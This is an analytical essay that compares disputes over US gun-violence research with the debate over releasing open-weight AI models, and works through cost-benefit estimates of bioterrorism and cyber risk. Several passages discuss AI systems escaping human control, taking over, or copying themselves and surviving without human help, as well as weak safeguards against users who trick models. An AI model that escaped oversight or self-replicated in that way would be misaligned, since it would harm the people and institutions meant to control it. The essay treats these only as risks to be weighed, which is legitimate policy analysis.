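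The budget change did more to reduce the CDC's gun research than the wording of the amendment did. *Firearms-Related Appropriations Riders* (Schwartz, 2019) explains that Congress left the CDC's total budget intact but told it to spend $2.6 million on traumatic brain injuries, the same amount it had reportedly been spending on gun research. CDC officials later told federal auditors that they had never read the amendment as a ban on research, and that they had cut back because they lost the money and learned they might lose more if they continued. *CDC funding for gun injury prevention fell by 92 percent*, Everytown for Gun Safety's analysis of the CDC's own figures, shows that this funding fell from $3.2 million in 1996 to about $270,000 in 2019.

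Dickey later wrote in a letter that he had acted because of a perceived "misapplication of the dollars by the CDC", but that he regretted that the research had not continued (Devaney, 2015, *GOP lawmaker behind gun control research ban has 'regrets'*).

### Whether research declined

Gun-control groups say the cuts caused a collapse in research. Everytown for Gun Safety's *New Study Finds 64 Percent Decrease in Gun Violence Research* (2016) announced one such finding, from a study the group had supported. Lott (2019), in *The Myth of the lack of Public Health Research on Firearms*, told a House subcommittee that research had not declined. He counted firearm articles in medical journals and found the number roughly flat from 1996 to 2012. He said an earlier claim of a 60% fall had measured gun research as a share of all research.

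Lott's own figures give nearly the same fall. He reports that the total number of medical articles grew by 133% over that period, so if the number about guns stayed flat, their share fell by 57%, to 1 ÷ 2.33 ≈ 43% of what it had been. The effect of the cuts depends on how much gun research there would have been without them. More than half of the expected articles were missing by 2012 if gun research would otherwise have grown as fast as the rest of medicine, but none were missing if it would have stayed flat anyway.

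Lott also found that only about 3% of the firearm articles published from 1992 to 2013 listed a federal funder. Much social science costs little because it uses records the FBI or CDC has already collected. But a study that interviews the relatives of 400 homicide victims needs money, and a count of articles weights it the same as a short paper based on public data.

MPR News' *Study* (2017) reported that gun violence received $22 million in research funding, 1.6% of the amount predicted from its death toll and the funding for other leading causes of death. Lott objected that a dollar may not save as many lives in every field. This is a good reason not to treat the 98.4% shortfall as a measure of underfunding, but it doesn't show that $22 million was enough.

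Federal funding returned gradually, rising by Lott's count from $1.9 million a year in 2011–2014 to $10.8 million a year in 2015–2018. Most of it came from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), even though Congress had extended the Dickey Amendment to the NIH in 2011. Lott attributes the growth in published research to private funding. The Fund for a Safer Future, a group of donors, had raised $16 million by 2013, some of it to build public support for stronger gun laws. Congress had cut the CDC's gun research to keep advocacy out of science, but the cut left researchers more dependent on donors who were openly advocates.

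For fiscal year 2020, Congress gave the CDC and NIH $12.5 million each for gun research, according to Good Morning America's *Congress approves unprecedented $25 million gun violence research*. *Public health and criminal justice funding for firearm injury prevention research* (Lin, Chang and colleagues, 2026) used a broad definition and counted a larger total in grants for 2020–2022, averaging $33.5 million a year from the NIH, $16.3 million from the CDC and $2.1 million from the National Institute of Justice. After the funding began, *CDC Statements Resurrect Concerns Over Agency's Past Anti-gun Advocacy*, an article in the NRA magazine America's 1st Freedom, repeated an old objection, complaining that some grants went to researchers with a history of supporting gun control.

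The return of federal funding is now in doubt. House Republicans proposed cutting the $25 million to zero in September 2025, according to Giffords' *House Republicans Defund Critical Gun Violence Prevention Programs* (2025). CDC's *FY 2026 Operating Plan* still lists $12.5 million for the agency's share, but that doesn't guarantee the money will fund any studies. In July, Stolberg's *Trump administration guts efforts to prevent gun violence, suppressing reports* (2026) found that the administration had met existing obligations but funded no new gun research, and had never awarded $12.9 million in grants announced in 2024. It had also removed a government-funded report on red-flag laws, which let courts temporarily take guns from people judged dangerous. A White House spokeswoman told Stolberg that the administration had stopped funding "wasteful, misdirected and counterproductive" programs.

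### Gun-trace records

Congress has also restricted access to data. When police recover a gun, they can ask the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) to trace it from the manufacturer to the first retail buyer. The ATF's trace database could help researchers learn which kinds of sales supply criminals, but since 2003 a series of budget provisions called the Tiahrt Amendments has limited who may see it.

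The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026) describes the history of these provisions. The House Appropriations Committee feared that releasing trace data would endanger investigations, police officers and the privacy of innocent people. The current version allows police and prosecutors to use the data and lets the ATF publish some statistics. In 2023 the city of Baltimore asked for records identifying the ten dealers that had supplied the most guns recovered there, and offered to pay the costs. The court ruled against the city on January 20, 2026. Courts have disagreed about the provisions. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit's *Center for Investigative Reporting v. USDOJ* (2021) found that they did not exempt the data at issue in that case from disclosure.

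Gun Owners of America's *ATF's Repeated Violations of the Tiahrt Amendments Cannot Go Unpunished* argues that gun opponents would use trace data to harass urban and high-volume dealers with lawsuits. Raw trace counts could mislead. Suppose police trace 100 of the 10,000 guns that one shop sold and 20 of the 500 that another sold. The first shop has five times as many traced guns, but a gun from the second is four times as likely to be traced. Researchers would need sales figures as well as traces to compare the shops more fairly.

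Related provisions stop the ATF from centralizing dealers' records and require the FBI to destroy buyers' identifying details within 24 hours of approving a sale. Studdert and colleagues could follow handgun buyers in California because the state keeps its own register, but nobody could repeat their study nationwide using federal records.

### Bellesiles and Lott

Two scandals around the turn of the century gave each side reasons to distrust the other's research. In *Arming America* (2000), the historian Michael Bellesiles argued that few early Americans owned guns, relying partly on probate records, which list people's possessions at death. Supporters of gun control welcomed the book, and it won the Bancroft Prize, a leading award for American history. Critics who checked the probate records could not reproduce his counts. He claimed to have read some of the records in San Francisco, where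 the originals had apparently burned after the 1906 earthquake, and said he had lost his notes in a flood. A panel of historians appointed by his university, Emory, questioned his integrity. He resigned in 2002, and Columbia University withdrew the prize.

The other scandal concerned Lott's claim that in 98% of defensive gun uses, people only have to show the gun. He first attributed the figure to national surveys, and later to a survey of 2,424 people that he said he had conducted in 1997. He said a computer crash had destroyed the data, and he could not produce records of the work. James Lindgren, a law professor who had also exposed errors in Bellesiles's book, looked for evidence that the survey had taken place and found very little, though one man said he remembered taking part. In 2003 Lott admitted defending his work online under the name of an invented former student.

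Lott's finding that defenders fired in 2% of incidents was hard to explain. If defensive uses were as common as in Kleck and Gertz's survey, about 32 of the 2,424 people he surveyed would have reported one, so a single shooting would have made up 3% of the total. Lott said he had weighted the answers to match the population, which could produce a figure of 2%, but nobody can check this without the data. In Kleck and Gertz's survey, defenders fired in about a quarter of incidents.

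Neither scandal settles the larger dispute. Lott's estimates of the effects of carry laws don't depend on the missing survey. He shared the crime data behind those estimates with other researchers, which is how critics found his coding error.

### Conflicts of interest and errors

A researcher's funding is a reason to check the work, but it doesn't show whether the work is wrong. In *Billionaire-funded 5th Edition of RAND's Gun Policy Report*, the gun-rights writer Lee Williams (2026) argues that the philanthropists Laura and John Arnold "got what they paid for" from RAND's reviews. RAND discloses that their organization, Arnold Ventures, supports the project. But Williams calls the latest edition as anti-gun as the first four, and he reports that RAND funded the project itself before 2018. RAND had done most of the work for the first edition by then, so the Arnolds' money can't easily explain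 that edition's conclusions.

Lott's complaints about RAND are more useful because readers can check them. He told Congress that RAND had left out dozens of peer-reviewed papers favorable to carry laws while including unpublished papers that found harm. He also said that RAND had wrongly described his book as giving detailed results only for homicide, and he cited the page where the other results appear.

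An interest in the outcome still affects how much a result should persuade us, and a company's finding that its own model is dangerous deserves more trust than a finding that it is safe. Suppose half of all new models are safe to publish. Independent testers pass 90% of the safe models and 10% of the dangerous ones, so a model they pass has a 90% chance of being safe. A developer's own testers pass 95% of the safe models and 60% of the dangerous ones, so a model they pass has only a 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.60) ≈ 61% chance of being safe. But a model they fail has a 0.40 ÷ (0.40 + 0.05) ≈ 89% chance of being dangerous, almost as high as if independent testers had failed it.

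Nearly every prominent company in the dispute over open weights gains if people accept its conclusion. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* observed that companies with closed models would benefit from greater scrutiny of open ones. David Sacks and other critics warned of "regulatory capture", meaning that safety rules could protect the largest companies from competitors. When Anthropic declined to sign the July letter, critics accused it of using safety to defend its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would shield American developers like Anthropic from competition, but wrote that this "has never been my goal".

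American officials have accused Chinese developers of open models of training them on the outputs of more advanced American models. If the officials are right, these developers used American models to build comparable ones cheaply and then compete with American companies. That would be a reason to question their motives, but it wouldn't show whether their models help attackers more than defenders. Similarly, Nvidia, which led the July letter, sells the chips that people need to run open models, but that interest doesn't refute the letter.

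Two accounts of GLM-5.3 show how to handle such interests. Anthropic, a competitor, judged the model's safeguards weak. Zhipu, its developer, helped write a framework that presents the release as careful and gradual. Both could be true, since a company can release a weakly protected model in stages. Anyone with enough computing power can check Anthropic's judgment by testing the published weights, but checking Zhipu's account would require its internal records or testimony from the partners with early access.

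Outsiders can test an open model without permission, but the developer of a closed model decides who may see its misuse logs and often how far outsiders may test the model. Privacy is a good reason not to publish individual records, as it is with gun traces. Developers could instead publish counts in a common format, or run researchers' programs on the logs and release only the totals.

### Safeguards and their record

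RAND publishes its rules for choosing studies, so critics can check whether it wrongly included or excluded a study. This makes favoritism easier to detect, but a neutral rule can still affect the result. For example, RAND's first edition mainly covered studies published since 2003, because earlier reviews had covered the older ones, but many of the papers favorable to carry laws had already been published by then. The *International AI Safety Report* summarizes research on AI, but no regular review seems to grade studies of open releases by fixed rules.

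RAND built a free database of state gun laws because such data were hard to find and slow to assemble (Hoch, Nabel and colleagues, 2026, *Development of the RAND State Firearm Law Database and Supporting Materials*). Researchers who use it can avoid simple errors, such as the wrong adoption dates in Lott's data, but they still have to choose a statistical model. Epoch AI has a public database of AI models and their release dates. A study of releases would also need to know when each developer changed its safeguards and who had early access, and companies report this information inconsistently.

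Registering an analysis in advance works best when the data don't exist yet. Crime records are already public, so researchers studying carry laws can try hundreds of statistical models on them and then register the one that gives the result they prefer. Active Site registered its laboratory trial of AI models before the trial began, and then published the main result, which was inconclusive. Few AI developers publicly commit to an analysis before testing their own models.

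Opponents rarely run studies together in either field. Kleck and Hemenway disagreed about how often people falsely report using a gun, but never ran a joint study to measure it. The nearest equivalent was the National Research Council's committee, which published an exchange with Wilson that at least narrowed their disagreement to homicide. Anthropic and Zhipu could agree on a test of attack and repair, and on what each result would mean, before either company saw the scores.

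Independent testing of AI has made more progress. AISI and METR test leading models, but they mostly depend on developers' cooperation for access to closed ones. Axios reported that Anthropic had endorsed a version of a Massachusetts bill that would require independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, with public reports. OpenAI endorsed a version without that requirement.

A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires the largest AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, and the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. These laws should reveal some failures that companies would prefer not to disclose. They will probably reveal much less about misuse of open models, because developers often can't see how people use them.

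Coroners and doctors, not gun manufacturers, report gun deaths in the United States. For open models, the hospitals, banks and police forces that deal with the harm would have to report it. The design of the reporting form would matter as much as the duty to report, as the vague checkbox on American reports of child abuse images showed.

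## Adding up a net figure when disasters are rare

Guns killed 44,447 people in the United States in 2024, so researchers studying a gun law have many deaths to compare. The worst harm people fear from open-weight models is an engineered epidemic that kills millions, which may never have happened. A net estimate still has to include it, because a tiny chance of so many deaths can outweigh all the other harms and benefits.

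Suppose the yearly risk of such an epidemic is 0.3%, and a release doubles it to 0.6%. The average wait for one epidemic is then 1 ÷ 0.006 ≈ 167 years. The chance of getting through ten years without one is 0.994¹⁰ ≈ 94%, compared with 97% if the release had changed nothing. Someone who initially saw a 50% chance that the release had doubled the risk would still see a 49% chance after ten years without an epidemic. An epidemic in the first year would raise the initial 50% only to 67%, unless investigators could trace it to the model. Ruling out a 0.6% yearly risk with 95% confidence would take about 500 years without an epidemic.

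Analysts handle such risks by multiplying the number of deaths by their probability to get expected deaths. If the epidemic would kill 10 million people, the additional 0.3 percentage points amount to 30,000 expected deaths a year. That is about two thirds of annual gun deaths in the United States, but the actual number would be zero in nearly every year.

### Rare shootings

Mass shootings are the nearest equivalent in firearm research. Reason's *Americans Can't Agree About How Often Mass Shootings Occur* quotes two RAND researchers' estimate of one mass public shooting a year for every 50 million people, or about seven a year nationwide. These account for about 0.2% of firearm deaths. The Rockefeller Institute of Government's *Mass Public Shootings* (2026) counted 20 in 2025, with 36 people killed and 97 injured. The Gun Violence Archive counts any incident in which at least four people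 are shot, whether or not anyone dies, and finds hundreds a year.

RAND warns that different definitions produce inconsistent trends as well as totals. For example, if surgeons got better at saving gunshot victims, the count of shootings with at least four deaths could fall while the count with at least four people shot stayed level.

Rare events also make laws hard to evaluate. RAND's *Challenges and Prospects for Estimating Joint Effects of Gun Policies* points out that researchers have only 50 states to compare, and that rare outcomes weaken their studies further. At one shooting a year per 50 million people, a state of 10 million would average two per decade. If a law halved the risk, the average would fall to one, but the state would still have a 26% chance of two or more in a decade.

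Forecasts of AI disasters also depend on what counts as a disaster. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 in which the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage. For an AI catastrophe that killed more than 10% of humanity within five years, the median was 1% by 2050 if AI progressed slowly and 5% if it progressed rapidly.

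### Greenblatt's estimate

In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, AI safety researcher Greenblatt (2025) tried to weigh a rare disaster against the benefits of open release. Greenblatt expects that publishing the weights of models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would kill about 100,000 more people a year on average than offering those models only through well-protected services. Most of those expected deaths come from an added chance of "somewhat more than 0.1% per year" of a pandemic like COVID-19, which Greenblatt estimates killed around 30 million people.

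These figures don't quite fit together. Thirty million deaths times 0.1% is 30,000 a year. To reach 100,000, Greenblatt would need either an added chance of about 0.33% or, at 0.1%, deadlier pandemics with an average toll of 100 million. The post does say that the worst pandemics account for much of the risk, but there is even less evidence about those.

At $1 million to $10 million per life, 100,000 deaths a year would cost $100 billion to $1 trillion. Greenblatt doubts that the ordinary benefits of open weights are that large, since to match that cost, open weights would have to add about 0.1% to 1% to economic output beyond what the same models would add as closed services. With 30,000 deaths a year, they would have to add only 0.03% to 0.3%.

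Greenblatt nevertheless thinks that releasing these models would probably do more good than harm, because it could reduce the larger risk that AI systems will escape human control and take over. Greenblatt puts the chance of such a takeover at roughly 30%, and expects perhaps 20% of people to die from this and other causes linked to advanced AI. Open weights let outside researchers retrain a model and examine its inner workings, which could help them learn how to keep AI under control. Open release might also make the public more aware of what AI can do.

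Twenty percent of 8.2 billion people is 1.64 billion. To offset 100,000 deaths, a year of open release would have to reduce that number by only about 0.006%. The sign of Greenblatt's estimate therefore depends on the assumption that open weights make a takeover slightly less likely. The post acknowledges that they might make it more likely, for instance by helping outsiders build more powerful AI. An increase of 0.006% would double the harm, and nobody can measure an effect that small in either direction. Readers who expect advanced AI to kill a hundredth as many people would need a reduction of about 0.6% to offset the same 100,000 deaths.

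One commenter disputed this assumption, writing that safety researchers had barely used the largest open models of the time, DeepSeek's R1 and V3, and worked mostly with much smaller ones. If so, developers could publish small models, keep the large ones closed, and preserve most of the research benefit until small models also became dangerous. Greenblatt replied that researchers did use some fairly large models and would use larger ones as their tools improved, but accepted that further open releases might hardly matter. The objection is strong, although a few teams did study R1. Greenblatt also concedes that the benefit would be much smaller if AI companies gave outside safety researchers better access to closed models.

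Other commenters disputed the death toll. One thought 0.1% was too low, and another pointed out that terrorists rarely choose the most damaging attack available to them. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* gives some support to the second view, noting that biological attacks remain extremely rare even though American universities produce nearly 10,000 PhDs in biology and related fields every year. Greenblatt answers that a handful of slightly competent attempts would be enough for probabilities this low, and that one widely reported attack could inspire others, as mass shootings have.

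Greenblatt does not campaign for releasing such models, which would impose "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain gain. In the post, Greenblatt asks developers who release them to leave virology out of the training data and to support screening of synthetic DNA orders. Greenblatt also says that open weights would probably become harmful once models could greatly speed up AI research or copy themselves and survive without human help.

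### What forecasters expect

Since nobody can count AI-enabled epidemics, researchers have asked experts to estimate the risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 people with strong forecasting records estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Parry and colleagues later asked 77 forecasters a similar question, before and after the forecasters learned the result of Active Site's laboratory trial. The definition in this second study also covered outbreaks that did $1 trillion in damage, and it included laboratory accidents.

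| Survey and condition | Median yearly risk |
|---|---|
| First survey, experts: no condition | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |
| Second survey: before the trial's result | 0.3% |
| After the result | 0.2% |
| A later trial finds that 25% succeed with AI and 5% without | 0.7% |

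The drop from 1.25% to 0.4% comes from a scenario that combined closed weights, protection against users who try to trick a model, and a legal duty to screen DNA orders and customers. It is therefore not an estimate of the effect of closed weights alone. Screening DNA orders would also hinder people who used an open model, so it might account for much of the reduction.

One of the conditions had already been met by April 2025, when OpenAI's o3 matched the virologists. Most of the experts had not expected this until after 2030. By their own forecasts, their median should then have risen to 1.5%, but the second survey, which began later and had different participants, still had a median of 0.3%. People may overestimate how much a piece of news would change their minds. They also make mistakes in both directions, since the first group underestimated AI's test scores and the second overestimated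 how much it would help in the laboratory.

The medians don't show how much respondents disagreed. In the second survey's first round, a quarter of respondents put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter put it at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference.

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, breaks the risk into parts, which makes the disagreement easier to examine. Righetti's model covers only individuals and very small groups. For each type of person, it multiplies the number of people by the share who could make a known virus, the share who would get past the police and other obstacles, the chance that someone would try in a given year, and the chance that an attempt would start an epidemic. The AI scenario assumes that AI models enable another 10% of science and engineering graduates to make such a virus and also help attackers plan. The calculation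 in the table uses Righetti's central figures.

| Who might attack | Yearly epidemic risk now | With AI help, before new safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 150,000 biology PhDs with laboratory training | 0.12% | 0.24% |
| 20 million science and engineering graduates | 0.03% | 0.69% |
| 200 million others | 0.01% | 0.21% |
| Total | 0.16% | 1.14% |

(Righetti's simulations, which allow for uncertainty in every part, give 0.15% and 1.05%.)

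Most of the added risk comes from graduates who could not have made a virus before. About half of it depends on a guess that AI would double the share of graduates and others who try. Without that increase, the total would be about 0.7%.

Six experts and five skilled forecasters reviewed the model, and their medians rose from 0.1% to 0.6%. They had read Righetti's draft first, so their agreement is weaker evidence than 11 independent estimates would be.

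Righetti estimates from simulations that the AI scenario would raise median deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. At $8.75 million per life, the 12,000 additional deaths represent a loss of about $100 billion. But a net estimate needs averages, which can be much higher than medians. Suppose five equally plausible analyses put the toll at 100, 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 50,000 deaths a year. The median is 2,000, but the average is 12,520. Righetti's 90% range for the AI scenario runs from about 1,200 to 305,000 deaths. If the uncertainty is lognormal, a lopsided shape often used in the model, the average would be about four times the median.

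### Adding research, competition, privacy and cost

Epidemic deaths and lower software bills have no natural common unit. NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the US Commerce Department, called it "extremely difficult" to quantify the marginal risks and benefits of open models and did not attempt a total.

Benefits must be measured against the same counterfactual as harms. If the alternative is a closed service running the same model, cheaper research counts as a benefit of release only when researchers need the weights themselves or could not afford the service. Savings from competition may already appear in the lower prices users pay, so adding both would count the same money twice.

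Few studies measure these benefits. *Beyond the Binary* cites an estimate that open-source software will contribute about 2.2% to national output in the long run, but that figure covers all free software, to which one model would add little. Developers had shared more than 160,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models by August 2025, but that total, like a count of defensive gun uses, doesn't show how much anyone gained or what they would have used instead.

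An analyst can price some benefits and leave the rest until the end. Suppose the priced items add up to a net cost of $2 billion, and the main unpriced benefit is that hospitals can keep patients' records on their own computers. The developer must then judge whether this privacy is worth more than $2 billion, which is easier than giving it an exact price.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) weighed the benefits of research against the risk that it helps someone cause a pandemic. It had to rely on forecasts for that risk, and compared them with forecasts for natural pandemics to help separate fears about technology from general pessimism about pandemics. Domain experts' forecasts implied that the yearly risk of an engineered pandemic would nearly double after 2030, while the risk of a natural one would rise by about half.

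Any total also depends on value judgments. Valuing a life at $10 million instead of $1 million multiplies the cost of an epidemic by ten. Counting expected deaths makes a 0.3% chance of 10 million deaths equal to 30,000 certain ones, but some people would pay more to avoid the first. A net figure also counts companies' savings on software against deaths that would mostly fall on other people.

### The value of waiting

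Because nobody can recall published weights, a developer may do better to wait even if immediate publication looks beneficial. Suppose there is an 80% chance that publishing a model would do 10 units of net good and a 20% chance that it would do 30 units of net harm. Publishing today has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = +2. If six months of testing would reveal whether publication would do good or harm, but the delay would reduce the benefit from 10 units to 8, waiting has an expected value of 0.8 × 8 = 6.4, because the developer would not publish a harmful model. Economists call the gain from waiting option value.

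If the developer could withdraw the model at the first signs of trouble, it would have less reason to wait. Suppose a prompt withdrawal limited the harm to 2 units. Releasing the model immediately would then be worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 2 = 7.6, more than waiting. This favors starting with a closed service, which the developer can withdraw. Even then, the developer can't learn much by waiting for a disaster that happens once in 167 years, but it can watch for suspicious requests, which are far more common.

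Waiting has value only if someone uses the time to learn or prepare. If the developer learned nothing from the tests and published anyway, the delay would reduce the value from 2 units to 0.4. If a rival published an equally capable model during those six months, waiting would prevent little of the harm. Withholding can also do permanent harm, since a hospital can't undo a break-in that the model would have helped it prevent.

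### Who has to prove their case

In *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Brooks argues that governments should allow powerful open models by default and restrict one only if evidence shows with confidence that it poses an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce. Brooks argues that keeping the best models closed would leave everyone dependent on a few companies, and that society has other protections, such as banks that block suspicious payments and suppliers that control dangerous materials. Brooks concedes that a developer may be unable to withdraw an open model, and would accept mandatory outside testing before release and a written explanation of the decision.

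This rule can work for fraud, where evidence builds up within months, but it works badly for epidemics. Suppose open release brings $20 billion a year in benefits, and an epidemic would kill 10 million people, a loss of $87.5 trillion at Righetti's value per life. The release does net harm if it raises the yearly risk of an epidemic by more than about 0.023 percentage points (20 billion ÷ 87.5 trillion), or one additional epidemic in about 4,400 years. No historical record could show whether a model raises the risk by more than that, so whichever side has the burden of proof will lose.

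Low confidence in an estimate is not a reason to treat the risk as small. If the yearly risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1%, the average is about 0.5%.

NTIA recommended in 2024 that the government monitor "leading indicators" before deciding whether to act, including the ability of the best closed models, since open models would probably match them within months or years. Monitoring them avoids waiting for a disaster, but an indicator is useful only if somebody has decided in advance what to do when it changes. O3's score on the virology test was this kind of warning, and it came years earlier than most experts expected. The time to respond has also shrunk. Comments submitted to NTIA mostly put the lag between closed and open models at 6 to 18 months, compared with about three months in Raschka's latest figures.

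Scott Alexander, writing on Astral Codex Ten, would make an honest prediction and then let governments react to the first serious incident. He argues that people resist preparing for disasters but respond forcefully after they happen, so campaigning for early restrictions would use up political goodwill and fail. He expects hacking to do billions of dollars in damage before governments step in, but not to destroy the internet. He finds bioterrorism scarier, but notes that the median attack by a non-state group kills no one. He argues that AI will make these attacks twice as effective before it makes them 1,000 times as effective, and he thinks a mail attack that killed two people would be enough to cause a ban.

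Alexander's strongest argument against his own view is that attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that none might happen between those two points. Suppose terrorists make a serious attempt once every five years on average, and AI takes two years to get from the first point to the second. The chance of no attempt in those two years, and so no warning, is e^(−0.4) ≈ 67%. Alexander expects AI to make attempts more frequent. If it tripled their frequency, the chance would fall to 30%, which is still high for a plan that depends on a warning.

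A ban after the first attack would also leave every published model in circulation, and governments might be slow to impose one. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert gave only a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict a model's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. Alexander's rule therefore suits hacking better than biology.

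In Anthropic's July statement, Amodei proposed testing every sufficiently capable model before release. Testing can produce evidence before anyone dies, but regulators would still need a risk threshold, and a national rule wouldn't bind developers in other countries. Open-weight releases can't be reversed, yet the US government's voluntary review doesn't cover any American open-weight models, according to *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026).

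### A worked estimate

Suppose a developer has a model that is good at both biology and finding software flaws. It can publish the weights or offer the model only through a well-protected service. A rival will publish an equally capable open model in four months whatever the developer does, so the analysts count only the effects during those four months. Like Righetti, they assume an epidemic would kill 2.5 million people. They value each life at $8.75 million.

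They consider three values for the added epidemic risk: 0.3, 0.03 and 0.003 percentage points a year. The highest would double the forecasters' usual baseline. In the middle case, four months of added risk means 250 expected deaths (0.03% × 2.5 million ÷ 3), or about $2.2 billion.

For cyberattacks, the analysts start from *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a GovAI study. Its respondents expected yearly damage from worms (programs that spread by themselves) to rise two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars, if AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers develop elite exploits. A single release that comes four months before an equally capable one should add much less. The other figures are invented, but a real developer could get them from a panel of experts, as *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) recommends, with each expert giving a best guess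 and a range.

| Effect of publishing over four months, in billions of dollars | Favorable case | Middle case | Unfavorable case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added epidemic deaths | 0.2 | 2.2 | 21.9 |
| Additional cyberattacks | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Cyberattacks prevented | −4 | −3 | −2 |
| Savings for users | −3 | −2 | −1 |
| Net cost | −5.8 | −0.8 | +22.9 |

The result ranges from a net benefit of $5.8 billion to a net cost of $22.9 billion, with a small net benefit in the middle case. With the other items at their middle values, publishing breaks even when it raises the yearly epidemic risk by 0.041 percentage points. The middle case assumes an increase of 0.03 points, and no evidence could reliably distinguish the two.

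The middle case is also a poor guide to the decision. If the analysts give it a 50% chance and each of the others 25%, the average result is a net cost of $3.9 billion, because the loss in the unfavorable case is much larger than the gain in the favorable one. The value assigned to a life matters just as much. At $1 million, the bottom of Greenblatt's range, the break-even point would rise to 0.36 percentage points, which is higher than the figure in even the unfavorable case.

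The table leaves out privacy and safety research, which together would have to be worth more than $3.9 billion over four months to make publishing worthwhile on average. Anyone who shares Greenblatt's view of AI takeover could easily reach that figure. It is equivalent to about 440 lives, and cutting the deaths Greenblatt expects by less than one part in three million would save more than that. An equally small increase in those deaths would double the estimated net harm of publishing. The analysts should therefore report the effect on takeover risk separately, so that readers can see how much the total depends on a guess about it.

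The developer could also remove virology from the training data. If this cut the added epidemic risk by 80% in every case and had no drawbacks, the average would change from a net cost of $3.9 billion to a net benefit of $1.4 billion. The developer would first have to check that attackers couldn't cheaply train the knowledge back in.

A trial that showed which case was true would also be valuable, because the developer would then publish in the favorable and middle cases and keep the model closed in the unfavorable one. On average, that would be worth about $1.9 billion more than never publishing, before subtracting the cost of any delay. No real trial would be that conclusive, but Active Site's cost $1.9 million, so even a far less informative trial could be worth running.
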